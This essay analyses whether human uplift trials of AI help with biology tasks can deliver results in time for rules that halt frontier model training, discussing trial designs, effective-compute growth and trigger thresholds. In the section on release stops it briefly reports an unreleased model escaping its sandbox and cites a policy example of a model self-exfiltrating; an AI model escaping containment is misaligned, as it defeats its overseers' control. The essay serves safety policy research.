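# Can human uplift trials halt AI training in time?

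## Training runs, uplift trials and halt rules

A human uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people with a dangerous task, such as making progress towards a biological weapon. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare what the two groups achieve. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, use such trials alongside other tests to judge how dangerous a model is. Some have also said that evidence of danger could lead them to stop training more capable models.

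A trial can test only a model that exists, and it takes weeks or months to run, during which developers keep training. The trial may well produce a clear result about one model after the developer has already trained a more dangerous one.

### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Most of the setting of these weights happens in pretraining, when the developer has the model predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text and other data, and adjusts the weights when it gets the answer wrong. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and argues that most other techniques merely harness the resulting intelligence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more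 than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer sets the model tasks, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, explains that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless.

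A training run is the whole continuous process of producing one model, including pretraining and later reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is included because it can add substantially to a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

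During a training run, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and can test them while the run continues. A checkpoint from pretraining has had no reinforcement learning, so it may be much weaker than the final model.

Researchers comparing models from different years need a measure that accounts for better methods as well as more computation. One such measure, effective compute, is roughly the training computation that older methods would have needed to produce the same model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives an example in which three times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient produce a ninefold increase in effective compute. A second year at that pace would multiply effective compute by nine again, to 81 times its original level.

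The arithmetic is more exact than the measurements behind it, because developers have to infer effective compute from how models perform. The first version of the same policy suggested loss on a test set as one way to track it (Anthropic, 2023). Pretraining loss alone would put GPT-4o and o3 at nearly the same point on the scale, which is clearly wrong for judging how dangerous they are.

One model's release also tends to overlap with work on its successor. After training ends, the developer still has to test the model and prepare it for users. A co-author of one large uplift trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates that the planned release comes days or a few weeks after training ends. The chips that trained the model are free during that time, and leaving them idle is expensive, so the developer has a strong reason to start the next run at once.

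Companies publish little about their training schedules. Liu (2026) reported in *Slamming on the Brakes*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a new model was still due soon and that the pause would affect later releases. OpenAI was therefore already working towards other models while one was close to release. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post, gw (2026) cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months and suggests that recent ones may have overlapped. This is weak evidence, but it fits Altman's statement.

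Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Their data come from one company, which measured loss on its own code. If the trend is real, models now improve far more during a delay of a few months than they did two years ago.

### What an uplift trial measures

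Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than similar people do with only other resources, such as the internet. An uplift trial measures it by randomly assigning people to these two groups. If people chose for themselves, those who used the model might differ from the rest in skill or motivation, and the comparison would mix the effect of those differences with the effect of the model.

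In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit 200 people with no laboratory training and give them a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. They assign 100 people to use only the internet and 100 to use both the internet and the model. Ten people succeed in the first group and 25 in the second.

The difference is 15 percentage points, so for every 100 people with access to the model, about 15 more succeed than would have without it. The risk ratio is 25 divided by 10, or 2.5. (Statisticians use "risk" for the chance of any outcome, even a success.) *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes this ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift and calls it the uplift ratio.

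Both the ratio and the difference are useful. A rise from 2 successes in 100 to 5 in 100 also gives a ratio of 2.5, but the difference is only 3 points. If nobody in the internet group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning in its own right, because the model has apparently let people do something they could not do without it. In a small trial, the internet group may also just have been unlucky.

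Trials need many participants to distinguish a real effect from luck. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the example runs from about 5 to 25 points. With 20 in each group and the same success rates, it would run from roughly −8 to 38, so the researchers could not rule out that the model had given no help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because they consider missing a real danger worse than a false alarm. Recruiting and supervising that many people takes time.

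A benchmark is much quicker. It scores a model on a fixed set of questions or tasks without human participants, and a developer can run it in hours or days. If the model in the example correctly answers 90% of a benchmark's questions about laboratory technique, that score does not show whether a beginner would ask it the right questions, notice a wrong answer or manage the work by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

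Uplift trials measure a model's ability together with the participants' skill at using it, and the METR post points out that many participants may be slow to learn to use a model well. A poor result for the model group could therefore understate how much the same model would help someone with more practice.

### What a halt rule can stop

A halt rule is an advance agreement to stop training when specified evidence appears. It is meant to keep models from reaching a certain level of capability, called the danger threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's current policy concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A cautious rule stops training well before a model reaches the danger threshold. The safety margin is the distance between the rule's trigger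 and the threshold, measured in multiples of effective compute.

"Stopping" can mean quite different things:

- A current-run halt stops the training run of the model under test.
- A next-run halt leaves the tested model as it is and forbids training a more capable one.
- A release stop keeps the model from customers and the public. The developer still has the model and can go on training.

OpenAI's decisions in August 2026, none of which followed from an uplift trial, show that a company can treat these separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited a security incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's critical level for cyberattack skills. The company paused some internal work on Astra and delayed its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber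 concerns* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold when some of that work resumed, as Liu reported.

How much a halt rule stops depends on its wording. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training, delaying deployment or both whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its safety measures. It was the first company to publish such a framework, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 others that have since adopted similar ones. In the current version of its policy, Anthropic no longer makes that commitment unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still commits to delaying in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

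Pachocki has since proposed a different kind of rule. As Kaplan summarises it, each company would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. An advantage of this proposal is that it specifies when training may resume. But developers could still improve their models in other ways under a limit on pretraining. Lorica relays Anthropic's worries that developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. A next-run halt that covered only new pretraining would have the same weakness, since a developer could build a more capable model from an old base model.

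### Why stopping release may not be enough

A release stop is the easiest of these measures for a company to accept, because the company keeps the model it has paid for. It is adequate if the danger comes only from customers and the public using the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy distinguished deployment risks, which come from active use of a model, from "containment risks", which arise "from merely possessing a powerful AI model" and could more plainly be called possession risks.

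Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the filters and monitoring on the developer's servers. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would not help much either. Anthropic judged that a thief could almost certainly undo such training for less than 1% of the model's original training cost.

Developers also use models inside the company, sometimes well before release, and outsiders know little about it. The 2023 policy gave the example of a model that escapes by itself during internal use. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported a real case, in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Staff can also misuse a model. Anthropic classed such misuse as a deployment risk, but stopping public release would not prevent it.

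Whether blocking release is enough depends on the threat. A model that gives beginners a great deal of help with biological weapons can't harm the outside world while it stays secured inside the company, so the main risk in relying on a release stop is poor security. A company with excellent security could reasonably train such a model and withhold it, but one that might lose the weights would need to stop before creating it.

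A company that runs a model on its own servers can partly reverse a release by tightening the safeguards if a later trial finds large uplift. The METR post argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case, provided that misuse is unlikely and the stakes in the meantime are not too high. Once a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot recall them.

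### Why the result tends to come late

A hypothetical timeline shows the difficulty of halting training in time. A developer trains three models, A, B and C, each more capable than the last, and researchers begin a trial of A as soon as its training ends.

| Month | Training and release | Trial of model A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | A finishes training; release follows within weeks | Researchers fix A as the model to test |
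| February | B starts training | Recruitment and preparation |
| May | B finishes training | Participants at work |
| June | Release of B; C starts training | Analysis |
| July | C is partway through training | Result |

The lag is the time from choosing which model a trial tests to when its result can stop a training run, and here it is six months. A current-run halt on A was impossible because A's run ended before the trial began. A release stop on A would have required the developer to hold the model back until July, but the result can still stop C.

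Whether that is soon enough depends on B, which no one has tested on people. Stopping C in July may prevent the first dangerous model if B is below the danger threshold, but if B is above it, the developer has had a dangerous model since May. If B has three times the effective compute of A, a rule triggered by A's result needs a safety margin of more than threefold to cover B, and a larger one to cover whatever C has gained by July.

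A preventive halt thus needs evidence about a model that does not yet exist, which a trial cannot provide directly because its participants need a model to use. Developers can allow for this with a wide safety margin. They can also look for earlier evidence by testing smaller models or checkpoints, forecasting what a planned run will produce, or using benchmark scores to estimate the uplift that a trial would find. All of these involve inferring what one model will do for people from results on another model or another kind of test, and a wrong inference could lead developers to halt a harmless run or let a dangerous one finish.

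## How long uplift trials take and what they have found

The hypothetical trial of model A took six months. The largest public trial of laboratory skills took nearly eight, not including preparation, from when participants started work on 26 June 2025 to when the results came out on 18 February 2026. That trial is also the best public evidence on how much AI models help beginners with the practical side of biology.

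### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, by Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

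The trial ran five days a week until 22 August, with 39 four-hour sessions totalling 156 hours. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used materials that Active Site describes as low-risk. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find methods and choose materials themselves. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet group. The people judging the results did not know which group had produced them.

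The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the model group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with the models having cut the success rate to about a quarter or having more than doubled it.

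The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

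Results for the separate tasks were a little more favourable to the models. In cell culture (growing cells and keeping them alive), 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates in cell culture were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. I would normally trust that comparison less, since the people who keep attending may differ between the groups. No other task showed a significant difference, and the internet group did slightly better in one.

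Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before seeing the results. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

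This is decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence about anything smaller. If a developer had planned to halt training once AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the pooled estimate would have shown fairly clearly that AI fell short of that threshold. The developer could not have used the trial to decide whether AI had made them twice as likely to succeed, because two lies well inside the interval.

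A rule would also have to specify which outcome counts. The researchers tracked how far people got as well as whether they finished, and a larger share of the model group reached 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. A rule based on partial progress might have triggered a mild warning in this trial, even though a rule based on finishing all the core tasks would not have.

### Why the result went out of date

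Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in physical skills that are hard to convey in text. A later analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND complicates that explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

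Rodriguez and colleagues looked closely at one task that starts with a planning step, which people can do entirely on a computer. Sixty members of the model group got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Bad planning, often after wrong advice from a model, seems to explain much of what had looked like poor lab technique.

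That affects how long the result stays useful. Beginners' hands-on skill probably changes slowly, but models improve every few months. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models could therefore find more uplift. Their analysis appeared on 6 November 2026, after the result itself and more than 14 months after the last session.

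Four new frontier models launched during the trial, as its co-author wrote for METR. Participants in the model group gained access to two new ones, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with less than a week to go. Letting them switch made the trial more realistic, but it also means the result reflects a changing mix of models. That is awkward for a halt rule that depends on whether one particular model is dangerous.

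Six days after the results came out, Anthropic explained why it had found such evidence hard to use. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because, with such trials, "more powerful models are available by the time they're completed".

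Anthropic describes two problems there, ambiguous results and outdated ones, and they need different remedies. More participants would make a result less ambiguous but no newer. Age also weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. If a year-old model gave beginners a great deal of help, its successors very likely do too, but a finding that it gave little help doesn't show how much the newer models give.

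### Quicker trials and what they leave out

In the fastest trials, people write plans or answer questions instead of doing laboratory work. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published by OpenAI in January 2024, describes an early example. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned people within each group to work with or without GPT-4. The aim was to test whether the model gave better access to information about creating biological threats than the internet did. OpenAI suggested that such a trial could serve as a "tripwire" that signals a need for caution and further testing. The differences were small and not statistically significant. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about ten months earlier, so even a trial without laboratory work can come after a model's release if nobody builds it into the release process.

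Anthropic built such trials into its process. It had novices work on plans for acquiring biological weapons, with and without its models, and published its findings on Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, the day it released the model. Findings from a trial of a finished model could hardly come sooner. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, write that these trials showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But they also describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, some with only 8 to 10 participants.

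Anthropic has since run a larger trial of this type with people who already know the subject. In 2026 it gave 33 doctoral-level biologists a planning task, some with its models and some with only the internet. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the rest, a statistically significant difference. However, even the best plans were not fully workable on paper.

A written plan shows what someone knows, but a grader has to guess whether that person could carry it out. The study by Zhang and colleagues, a joint project of the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, went further and gave novices long problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the most demanding. It had 57 participants. Ten had no scientific background and worked through many questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and working without them. The other 47 could program, and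 most did a single task, either with AI models or without them.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which is somewhat larger than the risk ratio for the same data. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so novices with a model were right roughly three and a half times as often.

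This study and the Active Site trial both used models from the middle of 2025, but the models clearly helped a lot with the computer-based tasks and may have helped a little in the laboratory. The people and the tasks also differed, so the laboratory setting may not explain the whole gap. A developer that had seen only the computer-based study would have been far more worried than one that had seen only the laboratory trial, even though both were respectable experiments.

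That study was also slow, even though its participants worked on computers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the data collection, and the paper came out about nine months later, in February 2026. Only 11% of participants used the new model.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small, short laboratory trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience were given a harmless task lasting about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three people in the model group succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one in the other group.

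With so few people, this result is very weak evidence. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still appear about half the time. The figures for two attempts are also slightly inconsistent. Romero-Severson and colleagues give totals of four out of five and three out of five, but mention only one extra success in the internet group, which would bring its total to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the second round is a poorer measure of what people can do alone.

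Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from this that people and circumstances vary too much for uplift trials to rely on statistical significance, and that researchers should instead record in detail where and how a model helps. I think that is good advice for anyone designing safeguards, and it is close to what Rodriguez and colleagues later did with the Active Site records. It is much less helpful for a halt rule. Such a rule needs a result that a company can't dispute even when a great deal of money depends on it, and detailed observations of ten people would leave a lot open to dispute.

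The pilot was small, but it still wasn't timely. The paper appeared in December 2025, and o1 dated from 2024. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that such studies can take months to plan and run.

A recent pilot outside biology shows how much faster a narrow trial can be. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a piece of AI training code run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. No group worked without AI, so the trial measured how much more one model helps than the other. That comparison could suit a developer that releases a new model every few months, provided someone has already compared the older model with the internet alone. The method works because a computer can time the code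 immediately, whereas laboratory experiments have to wait for living cells to grow.

### Where the time goes

The lag starts only when researchers choose the model to test, so work they finish earlier takes money and effort but doesn't delay the result. An organisation that runs trials regularly could therefore avoid much of the delay by having everything ready when a new model arrives.

| Stage | In the Active Site trial | With a standing team |
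| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | New tasks, which the team had to invent and pilot | Reuse of tasks, success criteria and analysis code |
| Ethics and safety approval | Review by an ethics board and a biosafety committee, including all amendments | Approval in advance for repeated trials, with the choice of model left open |
| Recruitment | 153 people free for four hours a day, five days a week | A waiting list, refilled with new novices for each trial |
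| Running | Eight weeks | Still about eight weeks for the same tasks |
| Analysis | Part of the 180 days between the last session and publication | Main comparison within days or weeks |
| Publication | Review by an advisory board, then release on 18 February 2026 | Result to the developer first, paper later |

The Active Site team had to do much of this for the first time. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, according to METR, and it cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. That is far less than the cost of developing a leading model. The co-author thinks trials are limited more by a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run daily operations, than by money. He expects later trials to be quicker and just as rigorous, and proposes running them about twice a year.

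Some of the first trial's problems should not recur, because the next team can base its plans on the actual completion rates. On the second day, the organisers had to relax the conditions for moving on from the warm-up task because too few people had met them. They had also badly overestimated how many would complete the core tasks.

Ethics approval need not delay each new trial either. Active Site's participants received new models partway through, so an approved trial can evidently change models. But an ethics board would want to review a trial again if the tasks or the risks to participants changed.

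Recruiting participants in advance is hard because each trial needs new people, since someone who has spent eight weeks in a laboratory is no longer a novice. The Active Site trial took place in the summer, and most of its participants were undergraduates. A team that wanted to start whenever a developer finished a model might struggle to find 150 people free every weekday during a term.

A trial could also need many more people. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, as in the Active Site trial, and researchers want to detect a doubling to 13.2%. For the 95% chance of detection that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, the trial would need about 530 people in each group under the usual standard for significance. The two groups together would have about 1,060 people, nearly seven times as many as the Active Site trial. With enough laboratory space, they could all work at the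 same time, so a bigger trial would cost more without necessarily lasting longer. Easier tasks or credit for partial progress would reduce the number of people needed, but the result would then be weaker evidence of whether anyone could do the whole job.

A standing team can do least to shorten the eight weeks of laboratory work, because cells take days to grow, many procedures have to follow one another, and beginners fail and start again. Splitting the work into independent segments, as Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest for other reasons, would let different people attempt different parts at once. But researchers could then no longer tell whether one person could complete all the work, which was the main question in the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to run longer so that more participants have time to finish.

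By contrast, the 180 days between the last session and publication look mostly avoidable. Hong and colleagues had written their analysis code before they learned who was in which group, and the main outcome only required comparing four successes with five. Part of the delay may have been deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped to fund the study, announced in *Latest from the FMF* that biosafety and national security experts would review the findings first, and that this review would determine whether and when to make them public. That is a sensible precaution for this kind of research, but a halt rule requires only that the developer, or whoever enforces the rule, has the result, and they could receive it in confidence months earlier.

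I roughly estimate that a well-prepared team might complete a laboratory trial like Active Site's in ten to twelve weeks: a week or two to set up the model and bring people in, eight weeks of work, and another week or two for the final measurements and the main comparison. Nobody has yet shown that this is achievable, though Active Site may provide a first test. MATS's *Active Site*, a page on which a research fellowship programme advertises projects, mentions a new novice trial in 2026 that will produce chat logs, weekly notebook entries and surveys. Active Site does not appear to have published any results from it so far.

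Trials of other threats may well take longer. The METR post points out that AI might help teams of experts design new weapons, and that testing this would be much harder. Experts are harder to recruit than students, and researchers would have to decide what counts as success at something nobody has done before. The trials would also need stricter oversight, since the participants might succeed.

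## Using a finished trial to stop the next training run

Even if a well-prepared team cut the lag of a laboratory trial to ten or twelve weeks, developers would keep training stronger models during those weeks. The result could still arrive in time to prevent a dangerous model, depending on how far the tested model was below the danger threshold and how quickly AI is improving.

### The timing condition

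Suppose that researchers test the most capable model of the day, which has effective compute E, and that the effective compute of the leading models grows by a factor of g each year. After T years, the leading model has effective compute E × g^T. If T is the lag, a next-run halt comes in time only if the danger threshold, D, is still above that level:

D > E × g^T

The threshold therefore has to be more than g^T times above the tested model.

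The Active Site trial took 237 days, or about 0.65 years, from its first session to publication. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, growth over that period would be about 4.2-fold (9^0.65), so a trial this slow could lead to a timely halt only if the threshold were more than 4.2 times the tested model's level. At the doubled pace the policy also describes, 81-fold a year, the threshold would have to be about 17 times that level.

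The same condition gives the longest lag a developer can allow. If the threshold is ten times above the tested model, the leading models reach it after a little over a year at ninefold annual growth, but after about six months at 81-fold annual growth. An eight-month trial would be quick enough only at the slower pace.

The formula assumes smooth progress, but models arrive in jumps. One unusually large training run could cross the threshold during the trial even if there seemed to be enough time at the average growth rate. The formula also assumes that researchers test the best model in existence. If they can test only released models, the margin also has to cover how far ahead the models that developers already use internally are.

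### Current growth and the limits of a single scale

Anthropic's ninefold figure is only an example, and current growth is probably faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

Better methods and data also increase effective compute. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses that they reduce the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in computation, this gives 50-fold yearly growth in effective compute, with a range of 10-fold to 250-fold across Ho's interval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a lower estimate for better methods, twofold to sixfold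 a year, which would imply total growth of 10-fold to 30-fold.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth during a 12-week lag | Growth during a 237-day lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 50-fold | 2.5-fold | 13-fold |
| 81-fold | 2.7-fold | 17-fold |
| 250-fold | 3.6-fold | 36-fold |

The required margin depends much less on the growth rate when the trial is quick. Between the slowest and fastest growth rows, it about doubles at a 12-week lag but grows more than eightfold at a 237-day lag. Since nobody knows the growth rate precisely, this is a strong reason to invest in faster trials.

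Ho acknowledges that the data are poor. Companies often don't publish how much computation they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can use them to track a long trend. A deeper problem is that efficiency gains can depend on scale. Ho describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compare the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much computation. A multiple of effective compute therefore has no fixed meaning without a reference model and a scale. A halt rule would have to fix both in advance, because otherwise a developer could choose a reference that made its progress look small.

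An alternative is to measure capability more directly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, each expressed as a single number, and found the numbers that best fitted the data. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses this method, and the leading score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, or 9 points during a 237-day lag. By comparison, 4 points separated the top three models in September 2026.

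Ho and colleagues admit that no single number captures what a model can do. In a recent example from Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A model's practical help with biology could also differ from its overall score. A model might improve greatly at mathematics without getting closer to the danger threshold, or improve modestly overall and get much closer.

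### Setting the trigger

A trial measures uplift, so the trigger for stopping the next training run has to be a level of uplift. The danger threshold might be the level at which the risk of a catastrophe rises unacceptably. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Such outbreaks have few precedents, but a rule-maker could use this estimate as a starting point for setting the threshold.

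Suppose a government puts the danger threshold at fivefold uplift and the trigger at twofold. Whether that leaves enough time depends on how quickly uplift rises with effective compute:

- If uplift doubles with every tenfold increase in effective compute, going from twofold to fivefold uplift takes a 21-fold increase. Even a 237-day trial would be in time at 50-fold yearly growth.
- If uplift doubles with every threefold increase, the same rise takes only a 4.3-fold increase. A 237-day trial would be barely in time at ninefold growth and far too late at 50-fold.

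Nobody has published results from the same laboratory trial on successive generations of models, so it is unknown how uplift changes from one generation to the next. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2024 and dropped a fixed safety buffer from its policy, because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

The rule also has to specify how strong the evidence must be. The Active Site trial neither demonstrated a doubling of beginners' success nor ruled one out. That result would not have stopped training under a rule that requires a demonstrated doubling before a halt, but it would have under a rule that requires a doubling to be ruled out before training continues. The two rules differ only in who has the burden of proof, and if that isn't settled in advance, a developer facing a costly halt would have a strong incentive to argue about it afterwards.

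Companies can set such bars beforehand. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial in which biologists with doctorates used its Claude Mythos Preview model to write plans for a demanding virology task. Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable if the average plan contained fewer than 1.8 of 18 possible fatal errors. The average was 4.3, clearly on the safe side of the bar. However, Anthropic had not promised to stop training if a model crossed the bar.

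### Which runs have to stop

A halt on the next training run has to cover any run that would produce a more capable model, even if it uses no more computation than earlier runs. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 used less training computation than the weaker GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. A rule that banned only runs larger than GPT-4.5's would have allowed GPT-5.

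Training runs already under way need a separate rule. In the hypothetical timeline with models A, B and C, the result of A's trial arrives when B is finished and C is partway through training. The developer can save a checkpoint of C and resume the run later, so pausing it need not waste the work already done. Pausing C doesn't address any risk from B, so a cautious rule would also require the developer to secure B and restrict its internal use until researchers had tested it.

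A better design might limit progress during the trial. For example, the rule could let a developer train models with up to three times the effective compute of the last model that a trial cleared, until the next result. The developer would reach that limit after six months at ninefold yearly growth, and after about three and a half months at 50-fold growth. A 12-week trial would therefore not delay training at either pace, but a 237-day trial would stop it for nearly two months at ninefold growth and more than four months at 50-fold growth.

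The advantage of such a limit is that a slow trial delays the developer and doesn't use up the safety margin, so the developer has a strong reason to pay for quick trials and help researchers start early. Someone must still judge how much closer three times the effective compute would bring a model to the danger threshold, and developers would probably resist the limit much more than a rule that stops them only after a trial finds a danger.

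### Applying one trial to every developer

A halt by one company would gain little time if its rivals were close behind. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale while the leading score was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the gap was roughly four months of progress. If one company's model gives beginners a lot of help, models from several others probably will soon, unless they were trained very differently.

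That makes a trial of one developer's model reasonable evidence about the rest. An industry-wide rule could treat any model of similar or greater capability as equally dangerous by default, and let its developer challenge that presumption with a trial of its own. One trial could also compare models from several developers against a single internet-only group, so testing two models would take three groups of people instead of four.

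Companies seem unlikely to accept such a rule on their own. After leading figures from the major developers called in July 2026 for help with slowing AI development, Fortune (2026) reported that experts think no single company can credibly slow down alone. Anthropic partly addresses this problem in its policy. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match their standard and to delay training if necessary. But this commitment depends on competitors already being careful, and worrying results from a trial of another company's model would not trigger it.

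Governments could impose the same rule on every company in their own country, but foreign developers would still be free to continue. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that technical checks on compliance would let the two countries slow down together without trusting each other blindly. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting inspectors inside laboratories and data centres to question staff and examine the hardware. These inspectors could plausibly notice a large unapproved training run, but they would find it harder to notice that a developer had greatly improved a model with modest computation.

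Limits on computation also weaken with time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the computation needed to match a given capability falls by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 a year. If a cap started at a tenth of what a dangerous model required, better methods would make it possible to train that model within the cap in about seven to ten months. An international halt would have to lower its cap regularly or also restrict research into better methods.

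Both countries would also have to trust the trial's results. A Chinese developer is unlikely to stop because an American company's contractor reports an alarming result, and vice versa. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China already requires developers to register and test models, and argues that both countries would benefit from sharing advances in testing. If they agreed on the tasks, success criteria and analysis beforehand, each could run the trial on its own models and let the other's scientists check the data. Such an agreement seems easier to negotiate than a halt, and would be useful even without one.

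### Trials every six months

Luca Righetti, the Active Site co-author who wrote about the trial for METR, thinks running a trial for every new model is infeasible. He proposes an additional series of thorough trials, perhaps two a year at first and more later. Each could test several models at once. Developers would still run benchmarks on every model in between, and the trials would help show how well those benchmarks predict real uplift.

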